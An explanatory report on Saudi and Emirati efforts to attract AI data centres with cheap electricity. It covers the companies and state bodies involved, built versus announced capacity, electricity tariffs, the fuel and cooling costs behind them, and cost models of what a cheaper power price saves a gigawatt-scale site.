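# Cheap Gulf electricity for AI data centres and the political and security risks of training models there

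## Who is offering power, who is building, and what runs there

Several Gulf monarchies, mainly Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), want the world's AI companies to put their computers in the Gulf. State-backed bodies offer low-cost electricity, land and finance. American companies bring the chips, and the hosts hope they will also bring customers. Speed is a large part of the appeal. In the United States a new AI site can wait years for a grid connection, while in the UAE the state plans power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, as the economic adviser Andrea Zanon points out in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. The risks come from working under another government's control and within range of its enemies. Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

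### What a data centre holds, and what a gigawatt means

An AI data centre is an industrial building full of cabinets, called racks, that hold specialised chips. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia has a near-monopoly on GPUs. Fast cables link the chips so that thousands can work on one problem. To keep them running, a substation takes power from the grid, batteries and generators cover outages, and a cooling plant removes the heat.

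Companies use this equipment, called compute, for training and inference. Training produces a model and often takes weeks or months. The developer feeds in enormous amounts of text and other data, and the computers gradually adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model predicts that data well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Inference means running a finished model to answer users.

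A large training run works best with its chips close together, and a long outage stalls the whole run. Inference consists of many small, separate requests, which a company can divide among several sites and redirect when one fails. Both require the model's weights to be on site, so a data centre used only for inference can still hold a developer's most valuable property.

The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), and the number of chips it can power depends on the chip model. In a recent order by Humain, the Saudi state AI company, the first 14 MW will run about 6,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. A further 70 MW will run about 21,000 GPUs of the later Vera Rubin generation, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up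 to 50 MW* (2026). That is roughly 430 chips per megawatt in the first case and 300 in the second, so a gigawatt could power roughly 300,000 to 430,000 GPUs.

A one-gigawatt site running at full power for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). The UAE used about 173 TWh in 2025, of which data centres took about 3 TWh, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie cited by Zanon. Such a site would therefore add about 5% to national consumption and use nearly three times as much as all the country's data centres did that year. bne IntelliNews' *xAI holds talks with Humane to lease data centres in Saudi Arabia* (2025) equates a gigawatt with the needs of about 900,000 homes.

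### The companies and the states behind them

The central company in Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates, is G42. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). He formed G42 in 2018, and it then developed language models, wrote applications and invested in data centres. When the sums became too large for a private company, G42 and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, created MGX, an investment company with a target portfolio of $100 billion. This history comes from Alexander's working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (2026). G42 and MGX together own Khazna, which operates most of the UAE's data centres. G42 also has a cloud business,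 Core42, and a subsidiary, Inception42, that brings AI into government and industry. A foreign company may therefore have a landlord, a local partner and an investor that share owners, including the national security adviser.

Separate state-backed bodies supply the electricity. The Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC) and the developer Masdar have financed a $6.1 billion project, due in 2027, that combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock. EWEC and the utility Taqa are also building a 1 GW gas-fired plant at Al Dhafra specifically for data centres.

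The American partners are OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT; Oracle, which runs cloud services; Nvidia; and Cisco, which makes networking equipment. The Japanese investor SoftBank is also involved. In return for advanced chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank are building in the United States.

Saudi Arabia entered later, and its structure is more openly governmental. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched Humain in May 2025. On 1 November 2026 the national oil company, Aramco, took 49% of Humain and left PIF with 51%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. The $667m in loans comes from a third state body, the National Infrastructure Fund. One loan will help pay for 25 MW of GPUs, and the other is for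 substations and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW.

Humain finds customers for some data centres that other companies own. At Oxagon, the industrial city of the Neom development on the Red Sea, the developer DataVolt will own and operate the data centre, and Humain is bringing in the customers, starting with Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out AI computers. At such a site, the operator runs the building and one or more tenants rent the machines or the space. Elon Musk's company xAI was also looking to lease capacity when it opened talks with Humain in July 2025.

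The other four states are much less involved, according to Alexander. The Qatar Investment Authority set up a national AI infrastructure company, Qai, in December 2025. Bahrain's 2017 policy of moving government computing to the cloud helped it win Amazon's first large cloud region in the Gulf two years later. Kuwait had no national AI strategy until 2024, but its sovereign fund has since joined MGX in buying Aligned, a large American data-centre operator. Oman's national telecoms company runs data centres. At the end of 2024 the six states had about 1 GW of data-centre capacity installed or under construction, most of it for conventional cloud computing. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had about 40% each and Qatar 10%. The six have no common AI programme and may bid against one another, which gives a company choosing a site some room to bargain.

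### What is running and what is still a plan

Announced capacity is many times larger than working capacity. Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of data centre capacity in operation in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021 and 440 MW in 2025, according to the communications minister (Arab News, 2026). The total covers all data centres, not only those built for AI. The kingdom's targets are 3 GW by 2030 and 6.9 GW by 2034. It added an average of 93 MW a year between 2021 and 2025 and would have to add more than 500 MW a year to reach the 2030 target.

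Humain's own goals are almost as large as the country's. In October 2026 it was aiming for 1.7 GW as early as 2027, which looks hard to reach given the state of its building sites. At Oxagon, work has begun on the first 100 MW, due in 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In February 2025, Neom and DataVolt had agreed on a first phase of 1.5 GW, to be operating by 2028. That phase has since shrunk to 360 MW, and 1.5 GW is now the planned size of the entire campus. Nebius expects to start using its share of up to 50 MW from the end of 2027, but its agreement is only preliminary. In Riyadh, Humain was still seeking a builder in October for a 100 MW site at Al-Saad, a contract worth an estimated $1 billion according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

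A shortage of generation probably won't hold these projects back. The minister counts 12.8 GW of power as available for data centres. An investment adviser told Arab News that the real constraint is at individual sites, where a project needs high-voltage substations, transmission lines and a connection date.

Khazna had about 300 MW running in the UAE in August 2026 and nearly 370 MW under construction or in commissioning, according to its chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). The UAE-US AI Campus, planned at 5 GW, is the largest AI project in the Gulf. Officials and newspapers often confuse it with its first phase, Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building for about $30 billion. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reported that the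 country's AI minister spoke of a 5 GW Stargate UAE in January. In May the UAE's ambassador to Washington announced that the 5 GW campus was under construction, but only the first phase is. Zanon writes that the rest "remains on paper", and since the Iranian attacks the government has been considering spreading it across the country.

The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE were due in 2026. Jasmin said that within about a year of the project's announcement, Khazna had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and begun installing equipment inside. The first advanced chips had reached the country by May, according to the ambassador's speech in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in October Khazna was still promising delivery in the fourth quarter. By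 5 December no report of an opening had appeared. Nearly all the good news about progress comes from Khazna and the Emirati government, which are both looking for tenants, but the enclosed buildings are stronger evidence of progress than most Gulf projects have.

Whether OpenAI will be one of those tenants is less certain than the launch suggested. When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, officials presented OpenAI as the first tenant, which would eventually take a fifth of the campus. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article that also ran as Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), that OpenAI had still not signed a lease and that the deal appeared to have stalled. OpenAI did not comment to the Journal, but it had told Reuters a few days earlier that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE.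 Jasmin had said in August that customers had already leased the nearly 700 MW that Khazna expected to have live within 12 to 14 months, but he did not name them. Both accounts could be true if another company, such as Oracle or a part of G42, holds the lease at Stargate UAE.

OpenAI has since expanded its business in the country without announcing a lease. On 2 November it signed four agreements with Abu Dhabi bodies, according to The National's *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (2026). They cover the use of its models by the state oil company Adnoc, government departments and Mubadala, and a five-year programme to spread AI through government, business and education. The agreements give OpenAI a reason to want computers nearby, but they do not commit it to renting a gigawatt.

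### Training or inference

The Adnoc agreement is also the clearest statement so far of what leading American models will do in the Gulf. OpenAI's GPT models will serve the oil company from inference infrastructure in the UAE. Official descriptions of Stargate UAE also concern inference, meaning answering users. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models, and the ambassador has said the campus could serve about half the world's population.

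In Saudi Arabia, Humain's cloud service already handles government and business work on Nvidia chips, and a second system with chips from AMD, a rival American maker, is also live. The American software company Adobe has agreed to move some of its regional work there, using AI on Qualcomm chips to caption data, which is also inference, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). Oxagon's stated use, "large-scale AI and cloud workloads", is less specific, and Nebius rents computers to other companies, which could use them for training or inference. Humain's Nvidia order includes a 50 MW block for an American client, which at the Vera Rubin rate is about 15,000 GPUs, enough for a serious training run. Humain has not disclosed the client or the purpose, and The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name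 the client either.

None of these projects is publicly designated as a training site, but most of the GPUs on order can train models as well as run them. A tenant could therefore switch a cluster to training without changing the building.

Gulf institutions develop their own models but do not always train them in the Gulf. G42 and its partners trained the first version of Jais, an Arabic model, in 2023 on Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer that the American chip company Cerebras had installed in Santa Clara, California. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi developed K2 Think, and the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority began ALLaM before Humain took it over. The location of the computers used to train those two models is unconfirmed.

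No leading American developer has publicly reported training a model in the Gulf. That alone is weak evidence that none has, since developers seldom publish where they train. The state of construction is better evidence. The first 200 MW of the only gigawatt-scale cluster with an American AI developer as its intended tenant had not yet been reported in service.

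## Why Gulf governments sell electricity cheaply to AI companies

The fullest written version of a Gulf offer is *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026), a brochure from the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT), updated in August. The ministry promises "globally competitive tariffs" held for 15 years and cites the same 12.8 GW of available power as its minister. It has set aside more than 80 square kilometres of land in five clusters close to power and water lines. Companies can apply for long-term building finance and expect an answer within four months, and qualifying investors pay no customs duty on imported GPUs. The ministry negotiates further incentives, such as help with infrastructure costs, deal by deal. It also advertises zones where foreign law would apply under a new Global AI Hub Law.

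The ministry also promises temporary power within six months, so that construction can start, and a full grid connection in less than 27 to 30 months. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, argues in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia can power AI data centers at faster pace than US* (2026) that the kingdom can supply AI sites sooner than the United States can. Bruch has a commercial interest because his company sells turbines to the kingdom, but long American connection queues make his claim plausible.

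The 12.8 GW figure is more doubtful. Saudi demand reached a record 77 GW in 2025, and MEES, an energy newsletter, warns that AI sites will add to the strain on supply at the summer peak. Data centres need the most cooling in the same hot weeks. With conventional chillers, cooling can take 35–40% of a site's electricity when the temperature reaches 45–50°C, according to the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (2026). In the same article, an investment adviser estimates that by 2030 data centres could require another 2.5 to 5 GW of capacity that can run on demand, which the kingdom would probably not need if 12.8 GW were spare all year.

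The catalogue gives no price for the electricity.

### Cheap, but not free

No Gulf government is publicly offering AI companies free electricity, though two remarks by Ellen Wald, who wrote a book on the Saudi oil industry, could suggest otherwise. In Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia's unbeatable AI pitch* (October 2025), Wald said of powering data centres with crude oil that "they essentially pay nothing", where "they" means the Saudis, who own the oil, and not their customers. She also recalled the kingdom telling carmakers that they "won't have to pay for energy" if they built a plant there. Neither remark describes what AI companies pay. Because the ministry negotiates incentives privately, a very large tenant might still win a rebate that cuts its price to near zero, but no such deal has come to light.

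The nearest thing to a published electricity price for AI is a five-year-old Saudi rate for licensed cloud-computing companies. The cabinet approved the rate of 18 halalas (4.8 US cents) per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in March 2021, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reduces power tariff to boost cloud computing* (2021). Al Arabiya's *السعودية.. تعريفة كهرباء الحوسبة السحابية تعزز التحول الرقمي* (2021) reported the energy minister as saying that it would cover existing companies and new ones that applied for a connection before the end of 2023. Saudi Arabia also has an "intensive consumption" tariff for industries that use a lot of electricity. The rates below, apart from the cloud rate, come from *Power Tariff*, the price list of Marafiq, a utility that serves the industrial cities of Jubail and Yanbu.

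| Customer | Halalas per kWh | US cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed cloud-computing company | 18 | 4.8 |
| Intensive user, electricity at least 20% of operating costs, on the transmission grid | 12 | 3.2 |
| Intensive user, electricity at least 20% of operating costs, on the distribution network | 18 | 4.8 |
| Intensive user, electricity 10–19.9% of operating costs | 18 or 24, depending on the network | 4.8 or 6.4 |
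| Ordinary industry | 20 | 5.3 |
| Ordinary commerce | 22, rising to 32 above 6,000 kWh a month | 5.9, rising to 8.5 |

A large AI campus would connect to the transmission grid, so its owner would want the 12-halala rate, but it is unclear whether data centres qualify. A committee led by the energy ministry chooses the eligible industries, and Marafiq does not list them. In December 2025, *AI and Energy* (Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Saudi energy think tank KAPSARC, assumed the 18-halala cloud rate in its cost model but noted that the exact tariff for data centres was "yet to be decided". The ministry's catalogue still did not settle the matter eight months later.

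The discounted rates also come with conditions. The communications regulator CST's *Request Electrical Tariff* limits the cloud tariff to applicants whose electricity makes up more than 20% of operating costs, and requires separate meters and accounts and a load factor of at least 80%. The load factor is average consumption divided by peak consumption, so a site that peaks at 100 MW must average at least 80 MW over the year. Under the Saudi Electricity Regulatory Authority's rules for the intensive tariff, *القواعد والضوابط والإجراءات التنفيذية اللازمة لتطبيق تعريفة الاستهلاك الكثيف للكهرباء*, a customer that falls short must still pay for the missing electricity, and one that falls below 76% loses the rate. These penalties could hurt an AI site whose consumption drops when tenants leave.

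The same rules end the discount in 2030 for any site that applied for its connection after 2023, but a 15-year promise made today would run until 2041. The ministry must therefore mean either a separate contract or an extension of the current scheme, and a company should ask which before relying on the promise.

Less is public about the UAE. Oxford Economics' *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale* puts industrial tariffs in both Riyadh and Abu Dhabi at about 5 to 7 cents, a fifth to a seventh of the average British tariff. *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Hundt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qatar and Bahrain, like Saudi Arabia, offer lower power prices in special economic zones. Most governments in the region do not let companies avoid the official price by signing their own contracts with solar or gas plants elsewhere, as technology companies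 often do in the United States and Europe. Companies can instead buy from the state-backed supplier or generate power on site, for which Abu Dhabi issues licences.

### How the state keeps the price low

"The price of electricity is whatever the government wants it to be," Pierre Pinson of Imperial College London told Middle East Eye, because the Saudi state controls almost every link in the supply chain. A state company, the Principal Buyer, buys fuel from Aramco and electricity from the power stations, then sells to the distributors. It also runs the tenders for new plants. Central planning lets the government order equipment early. The energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the kingdom had bought its gas turbines from Siemens and GE through 2028 (Halabi and Itayim, 2025, *Saudi’s new energy moment*).

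Fuel is the largest source of the discount. In late 2025 Saudi Arabia generated about 60% of its electricity from natural gas, a little more than a third from crude and fuel oil, and about 2% from solar power. Gas sells for about $2.15 per million British thermal units (Btu) domestically, compared with more than $12 in Europe and Asia. A modern plant that converts half the heat in its gas into electricity needs about 6,800 Btu per kilowatt-hour, so its fuel costs 1.5 cents per kWh at the Saudi price and more than 8 cents at the foreign price. With Saudi gas, a tariff of 18 halalas (4.8 cents) leaves more than 3 cents for the power station and the grid, which may well be enough for the state to sell cheap electricity without its power companies losing money. Aramco accepts a lower price for its gas instead.

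Other customers also contribute. The national utility adds 2 halalas per kWh to the bills of industrial, commercial and agricultural businesses that do not qualify for the intensive tariff, according to Saudi Electricity Company's *SEC Calls on Establishments to Apply for the Intensive Electricity Consumption Tariff* (2025). The basic household rate will rise from 18 halalas to 21 on 1 January 2027, according to Shorouk News' *السعودية تعلن زيادة في أسعار الكهرباء ابتداء من 1 يناير المقبل* (2026). Until now, an ordinary home has paid the same rate as a cloud company on the special tariff. The increase comes in a year when the economy is expected to shrink by 3.3% because of the Iran war, according to Khaberni's *السعودية تعدل أسعار الكهرباء والمياه بدءاً من يناير 2027* (2026). The government is making monthly payments to many citizens to help with the increase. A company would value a 15-year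 price guarantee because the state can otherwise raise its rates at will.

### Why solar power at one cent does not mean AI at one cent

Saudi Arabia has some of the cheapest solar power in the world. The Shuaiba project near Jeddah sells electricity at 1.04 cents per kWh, and a project at Najran sells it at 1.09 cents. Mint's *Saudi Arabia wants to host the world’s cheapest data centres* (February 2026) links Shuaiba's price directly to the kingdom's AI plans. But these prices cover only electricity at the solar farm while the sun is shining. A data centre also needs power at night, and someone has to pay for the grid and for the batteries or gas plants that supply electricity after dark.

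Solar power alone costs about 1.5 cents per kWh, according to a BloombergNEF estimate cited by EnterpriseAM. EnterpriseAM reports that solar panels with batteries could meet up to 99.5% of a data centre's steady demand for 7 cents per kWh. The remaining 0.5% equals about 44 hours of full demand a year, so the site would still need another source.

The UAE's $6.1 billion project to supply 1 GW of solar power around the clock suggests that 7 cents per kWh is a realistic cost. If investors recover that sum over 25 years with a 7% return, the capital cost alone is about 6 cents per kWh. Seven cents is more than any of the intensive tariffs. If the Saudi state supplied a gigawatt from solar and batteries at that cost and charged 18 halalas (4.8 cents) per kWh, it would lose about 2.2 cents on every kilowatt-hour, or $190 million a year.

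Using solar power by day and gas by night is cheaper, and the kingdom is adding both. But solar still supplies so little of its electricity that the real cost of powering an AI site depends mostly on gas and oil.

### What it costs to burn a barrel

Economists measure the cost of burning oil domestically by its opportunity cost, which is the revenue the state gives up by not exporting it. Saudi Arabia can produce a barrel for less than $10 and sell it abroad for several times as much, and the dispute is over whether to use the production cost or the export price.

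A barrel of crude contains about 5.8 million Btu of heat, equal to 1,700 kWh, and a power station turns less than half of it into electricity. The table uses assumed conversion rates of 35% for an older oil-fired plant and 45% for an efficient one, though actual Saudi plants may differ. At 35%, a barrel yields 595 kWh of electricity, so a one-gigawatt site running at full power uses 14.7 million barrels a year, or about 40,000 a day.

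| Value placed on a barrel | Fuel cost per kWh, 35% efficient plant | Fuel cost per kWh, 45% efficient plant | Fuel for 1 GW for a year, 35% efficient plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (upper end of production cost) | 1.7 cents | 1.3 cents | $147 million |
| $70 (an illustrative export price) | 11.8 cents | 9.2 cents | $1.03 billion |
| $100 (passed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022) | 16.8 cents | 13.1 cents | $1.47 billion |

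At 18 halalas per kilowatt-hour, the electricity from one barrel sells for about $29 if the plant is 35% efficient and $37 if it is 45% efficient. That is far more than the barrel costs to produce but far less than the $70 it would sell for abroad. Over a year, the gigawatt site would pay about $420 million for electricity made from oil worth $1.03 billion abroad. The return on the oil is lower still, because the $420 million also has to cover the power station and the grid.

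Wald and Greg Priddy, an energy analyst at the Center for the National Interest in Washington, think the export price is the wrong one to use. Priddy argues that Saudi Arabia could pump an extra half a million barrels a day for data centres "and not give up anything on exports". At 35% efficiency, that much oil would power about 12 GW of data centres, four times the kingdom's target for 2030. Market conditions supported the argument in October 2025, when they spoke. The world was producing 1.9 million barrels a day more than it consumed, and the International Energy Agency thought the surplus might reach 4 million in 2026. Extra Saudi exports would have pushed the price down, so the kingdom had good reason to leave oil in the ground.

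But oil in the ground is still worth something, because the kingdom can sell it later. Suppose it would otherwise sell a barrel for $70 in 20 years. At an interest rate of 7%, that sale is worth about $18 today. Burning the barrel would then cost $18, plus the expense of pumping it now instead of later, which could be less than the $29 the electricity earns. If the kingdom could instead sell the barrel for $70 this year, burning it would cost the full $70 and the deal would lose money. Wald similarly says burning crude is worthwhile if the kingdom can make more that way than by exporting it.

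The government does not seem to regard oil as free fuel, since Halabi and Itayim report that it is converting or retiring 23 GW of oil-fired power stations in favour of gas. Priddy expects the kingdom to use its new gas at home and not to export it, so the $12 foreign price is a poor guide to what the kingdom gives up by using gas in data centres. But as long as other Saudi power stations burn oil, gas that goes to an AI site cannot replace that oil, so even a data centre that runs entirely on gas can leave the kingdom burning more oil.

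Disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf, has since changed the calculation in two opposite ways. It tends to raise the world oil price by reducing supply, so barrels that can still be exported are worth more. Barrels that cannot leave have no foreign buyer for now, so burning them costs little more than pumping them. Saudi Arabia may have both kinds at once, because it can send some crude by pipeline to the Red Sea coast. Oil burned there competes with exports, while surplus oil stuck in the east may not. During a blockade, powering a site in Dammam could therefore be almost free for the state, while powering one in Jeddah could be very expensive. But the Red Sea route has also been disrupted, and Hundt and colleagues describe heavy investment across the region in ways around both chokepoints. Fewer barrels will be stuck as those come into use, so a temporary blockade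 is a poor basis for a 15-year price.

The claim that cheap power costs the kingdom nothing was partly right during the 2025 oil glut, and may be right now for oil that can't be exported. But over the life of a data centre, the kingdom will probably subsidise the power to some extent whenever the extra demand keeps plants burning oil it could have exported.

### What the governments want in return

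Officials and analysts most often cite the need for income after oil. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a report for the Middle East Institute in Washington, describes AI as a hedge against oil bringing in less money and influence. Selling electricity to AI companies cannot provide that income by itself, since the same fuel often earns more abroad. The money would have to come from owning the data centres and the computers in them. The low tariff therefore makes more sense where the state owns them. A discount to Humain, for example, mostly moves money from one part of the Saudi state to another. When a private developer owns the site and rents it to a foreign company, more of the discount goes to companies outside the state.

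The governments also hope to sell computing abroad much as they sell oil. Rajit Nanda, the chief executive of DataVolt, predicts in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026) that the kingdom will be one of the world's largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years. Nanda has a commercial interest in filling data centres, and the kingdom is starting from a small base. Still, computing would give Gulf countries an export that doesn't have to pass through Hormuz by tanker. Soliman adds that a country supplying both oil and computing would be politically harder for its partners to ignore.

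Judging by the concessions Gulf governments have made, closer ties with Washington are probably a stronger motive than their public statements about investment suggest. The Gulf states depend on the United States for advanced chips, and AI projects give American companies and officials a stake in the region. To strengthen these ties, the UAE has made concessions on China and promised to invest in Stargate. Saudi Arabia has made similar gestures. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in October 2025 that he would "never" buy technology from the Chinese company Huawei, although China is the largest buyer of Saudi oil.

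Prestige and domestic use also matter, though it is harder to judge how much. Saudi Arabia named 2026 its Year of Artificial Intelligence. According to Soliman, Gulf leaders want AI for defence, intelligence, health care and industry, and want to develop the technology as well as buy it. Local data centres serve these aims even if they earn little from foreign customers. A government with these aims may tolerate losses that a commercial power company would not.

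Earlier attempts to build industries on cheap energy had mixed results. Saudi Arabia built a successful petrochemical industry, which suited the kingdom because oil and gas are the raw material as well as the fuel. Cheap energy did much less for heavy manufacturing, including car plants, because foreign companies hesitated to put complex, expensive factories in the Gulf and the kingdom lacked enough skilled workers to run them.

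An AI data centre, like a petrochemical plant, runs day and night on large amounts of electricity and can sell to customers abroad, but once built it needs far fewer workers than a car factory. Most of the money goes into imported machines, whose supply depends on the US government. Alshehri and colleagues found that further cuts to the electricity tariff would bring only limited benefit, and that efficient hardware and keeping the computers busy mattered more. Priddy calls cheap electricity Saudi Arabia's "one real comparative advantage" in AI and says that almost every other consideration favours building elsewhere. By contrast, Alexander's research for the Baker Institute lists capital, political commitment and location as Gulf advantages, as well as cheap power. The Saudi ministry seems to have accepted that cheap electricity will not be enough, since in its catalogue it gives as much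 attention to finance, duty-free chips and fast permits as to the tariff.

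## Calculating what cheap or free power is worth

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI computers, because the chips are so expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, modelled a typical American data centre with 1 GW of computers, owned and run by a large technology company. It estimated that the data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, including the yearly share of what the company paid for servers and buildings. Free electricity would cut that by about 7%.

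### The sum for one gigawatt

The yearly electricity bill is five numbers multiplied together:

capacity of the computers × hours in a year × utilisation × PUE × price per kWh

Utilisation is the average power the computers draw as a share of their maximum. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. At a PUE of 1.14, cooling and other equipment use 14 units of electricity for every 100 the computers use.

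Epoch assumes a utilisation of 71%, a PUE of 1.14 and a price of 8.34 cents per kWh. The price is an average of 2024 industrial rates, weighted towards the states with the most data centre projects. The site therefore uses 1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.71 × 1.14, or about 7.1 TWh a year, which costs $591 million.

The table repeats the calculation with Gulf electricity prices and keeps the other costs at US levels. The UAE price of 7.7 cents comes from *Datacenters in the Desert* (Hassan, ElZeftawy and Mahmoud, 2025) and is higher than Oxford Economics' 5 to 7 cents for Abu Dhabi.

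| Price per kWh | PUE | Electricity used | Yearly bill | Saving against the US site | Saving as a share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.34 cents (US average) | 1.14 | 7.1 TWh | $591 million | – | – |
| 4.8 cents (Saudi cloud rate) | 1.14 | 7.1 TWh | $340 million | $251 million | 3.0% |
| 4.8 cents | 1.3 | 8.1 TWh | $388 million | $203 million | 2.4% |
| 4.8 cents | 1.5 | 9.3 TWh | $448 million | $144 million | 1.7% |
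| 3.2 cents (lowest Saudi intensive rate) | 1.5 | 9.3 TWh | $299 million | $293 million | 3.4% |
| 7.7 cents (UAE) | 1.5 | 9.3 TWh | $718 million | –$127 million | –1.5% |
| Free | any | – | $0 | $591 million | 7.0% |

A saving of $144 million or $251 million a year is worthwhile, but small compared with the other costs. The percentages depend heavily on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch's total rises to about $13 billion a year if the company replaces its IT equipment every three years, and falls to $7 billion if the equipment lasts seven. Free power would save 4.5% of the total in the first case and 8.4% in the second.

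Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, puts electricity's share of costs higher. It expects power for a 1 GW site with Vera Rubin chips to cost $1.3 billion a year and hardware depreciation to cost six times as much, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Electricity is then about a seventh of the two combined. But at Epoch's PUE, that bill implies a price of about 13 cents per kWh even if the computers run at full power all year, well above the average American industrial price.

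The calculation also suggests that an AI company might not qualify for the Saudi cloud rate. Electricity must make up more than 20% of operating costs, and a company that owns its chips could fall short if the regulator counts depreciation as an operating cost. A site whose computers average 71% of their peak would probably also miss the required load factor of 80%.

### Why heat eats into the discount

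A conventional chiller, like a refrigerator, pumps heat from the building to the air outside, and it uses more electricity per unit of heat when that air is hotter. If cooling takes 35–40% of a site's electricity, as it can in the hottest Saudi weeks, and the computers use all the rest, the PUE is about 1.5 to 1.7.

Alshehri and colleagues, who studied Saudi data centre costs for KAPSARC, put the average PUE of existing Saudi data centres at about 1.5. Such a site needs 32% more electricity than Epoch's American one to do the same computing, so the 42% discount on the Saudi price lowers the bill by only 24%. At that PUE, a Gulf tariff saves money only if it is below about 6.3 cents per kWh. The Saudi rates are well below that, but Oxford Economics' range for Abu Dhabi includes rates above and below it.

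Newer cooling designs can recover part of the loss. Direct-to-chip systems run liquid through metal plates attached to the chips, and immersion systems submerge whole servers in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. Liquid carries heat better than air and can be warmer while still cooling the chips, so the site needs less refrigeration to release the heat outdoors. It may still need chillers or evaporating water on the hottest days.

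Estimates of how well this works in the Gulf vary. Hassan and colleagues give a PUE above 1.8 for air cooling in deserts and 1.3 to 1.5 for evaporative, immersion or seawater systems. An investment adviser told Arab News that liquid cooling could bring PUE down to between 1.04 and 1.2, which includes the 1.14 of Epoch's American site. Oxagon's target of below 1.3 is a safer guide, and at 1.3 the site would save $203 million a year. The Saudi average probably overstates the PUE of a new AI site, because it comes mostly from older, air-cooled buildings, and the densest AI racks need liquid cooling in any climate.

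Evaporative cooling saves electricity but uses scarce water. *How the Middle East and North Africa can optimize the region's data centres* (Obeid and Abulenein, 2026) estimates that evaporative systems use 1.5 to 2 litres per kWh of cooling. If evaporation removed all the heat from Epoch's gigawatt of computers, the site would need 9 to 12 million cubic metres of water a year. Desalinating seawater takes 3 to 4 kWh per cubic metre, so producing that much would add less than 1% to the site's electricity use. The water and the pipes to carry it are likely to be harder to get than the power for desalination.

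### Why a Saudi study gives electricity more weight

Alshehri and colleagues borrowed their method from the economics of power stations. They calculated the lowest price at which a data centre could sell its computing and still break even over 15 years. They added the construction cost to the running costs for all 15 years, then divided the total by the amount of computing done. They discounted both future costs and future computing by 10% a year. The result is a price per EFLOP, which is a billion billion calculations.

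For each kilowatt of computers, they assumed $10,000 to build the site and $1,000 a year to maintain it. Electricity at 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a PUE of 1.5 and computers running at 80% of capacity, adds $505 a year. The discounted total over the 15 years is about $22,600, or $0.51 per EFLOP, which is their baseline. Electricity makes up 19% of that cost.

They estimated that doubling the tariff would raise the cost at a site with a PUE of 1.7 by at least 10%, though their formula gives about 20%. Halving the tariff would lower the baseline cost from 51 cents to 46, while running the site at 40% of capacity instead of 80% would raise it to about 92 cents, according to the formula. This supports their conclusion that further tariff cuts would bring only limited benefit.

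Electricity's share of the cost is 19% in this study and 7% in Epoch's, although the bills are similar, at $505 million and $591 million a year per gigawatt. The shares differ because Epoch's other costs are much higher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates the capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of servers, of which $30 billion is IT hardware and $14 billion is the building, power equipment and other costs. The Saudi study's capital cost is $10,000 per kilowatt, or $10 billion per gigawatt, which is less than Epoch's figure even without the IT hardware. The Saudi study also spreads that sum over 15 years, with no separate allowance for replacing outdated chips, whereas Epoch writes off servers much faster than buildings.

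Epoch's model is therefore the better guide for a company that buys its own GPUs. The Saudi model more closely fits an operator such as DataVolt, which owns the building and rents it out. Cheap electricity matters more to that operator, unless its tenants pay the bill.

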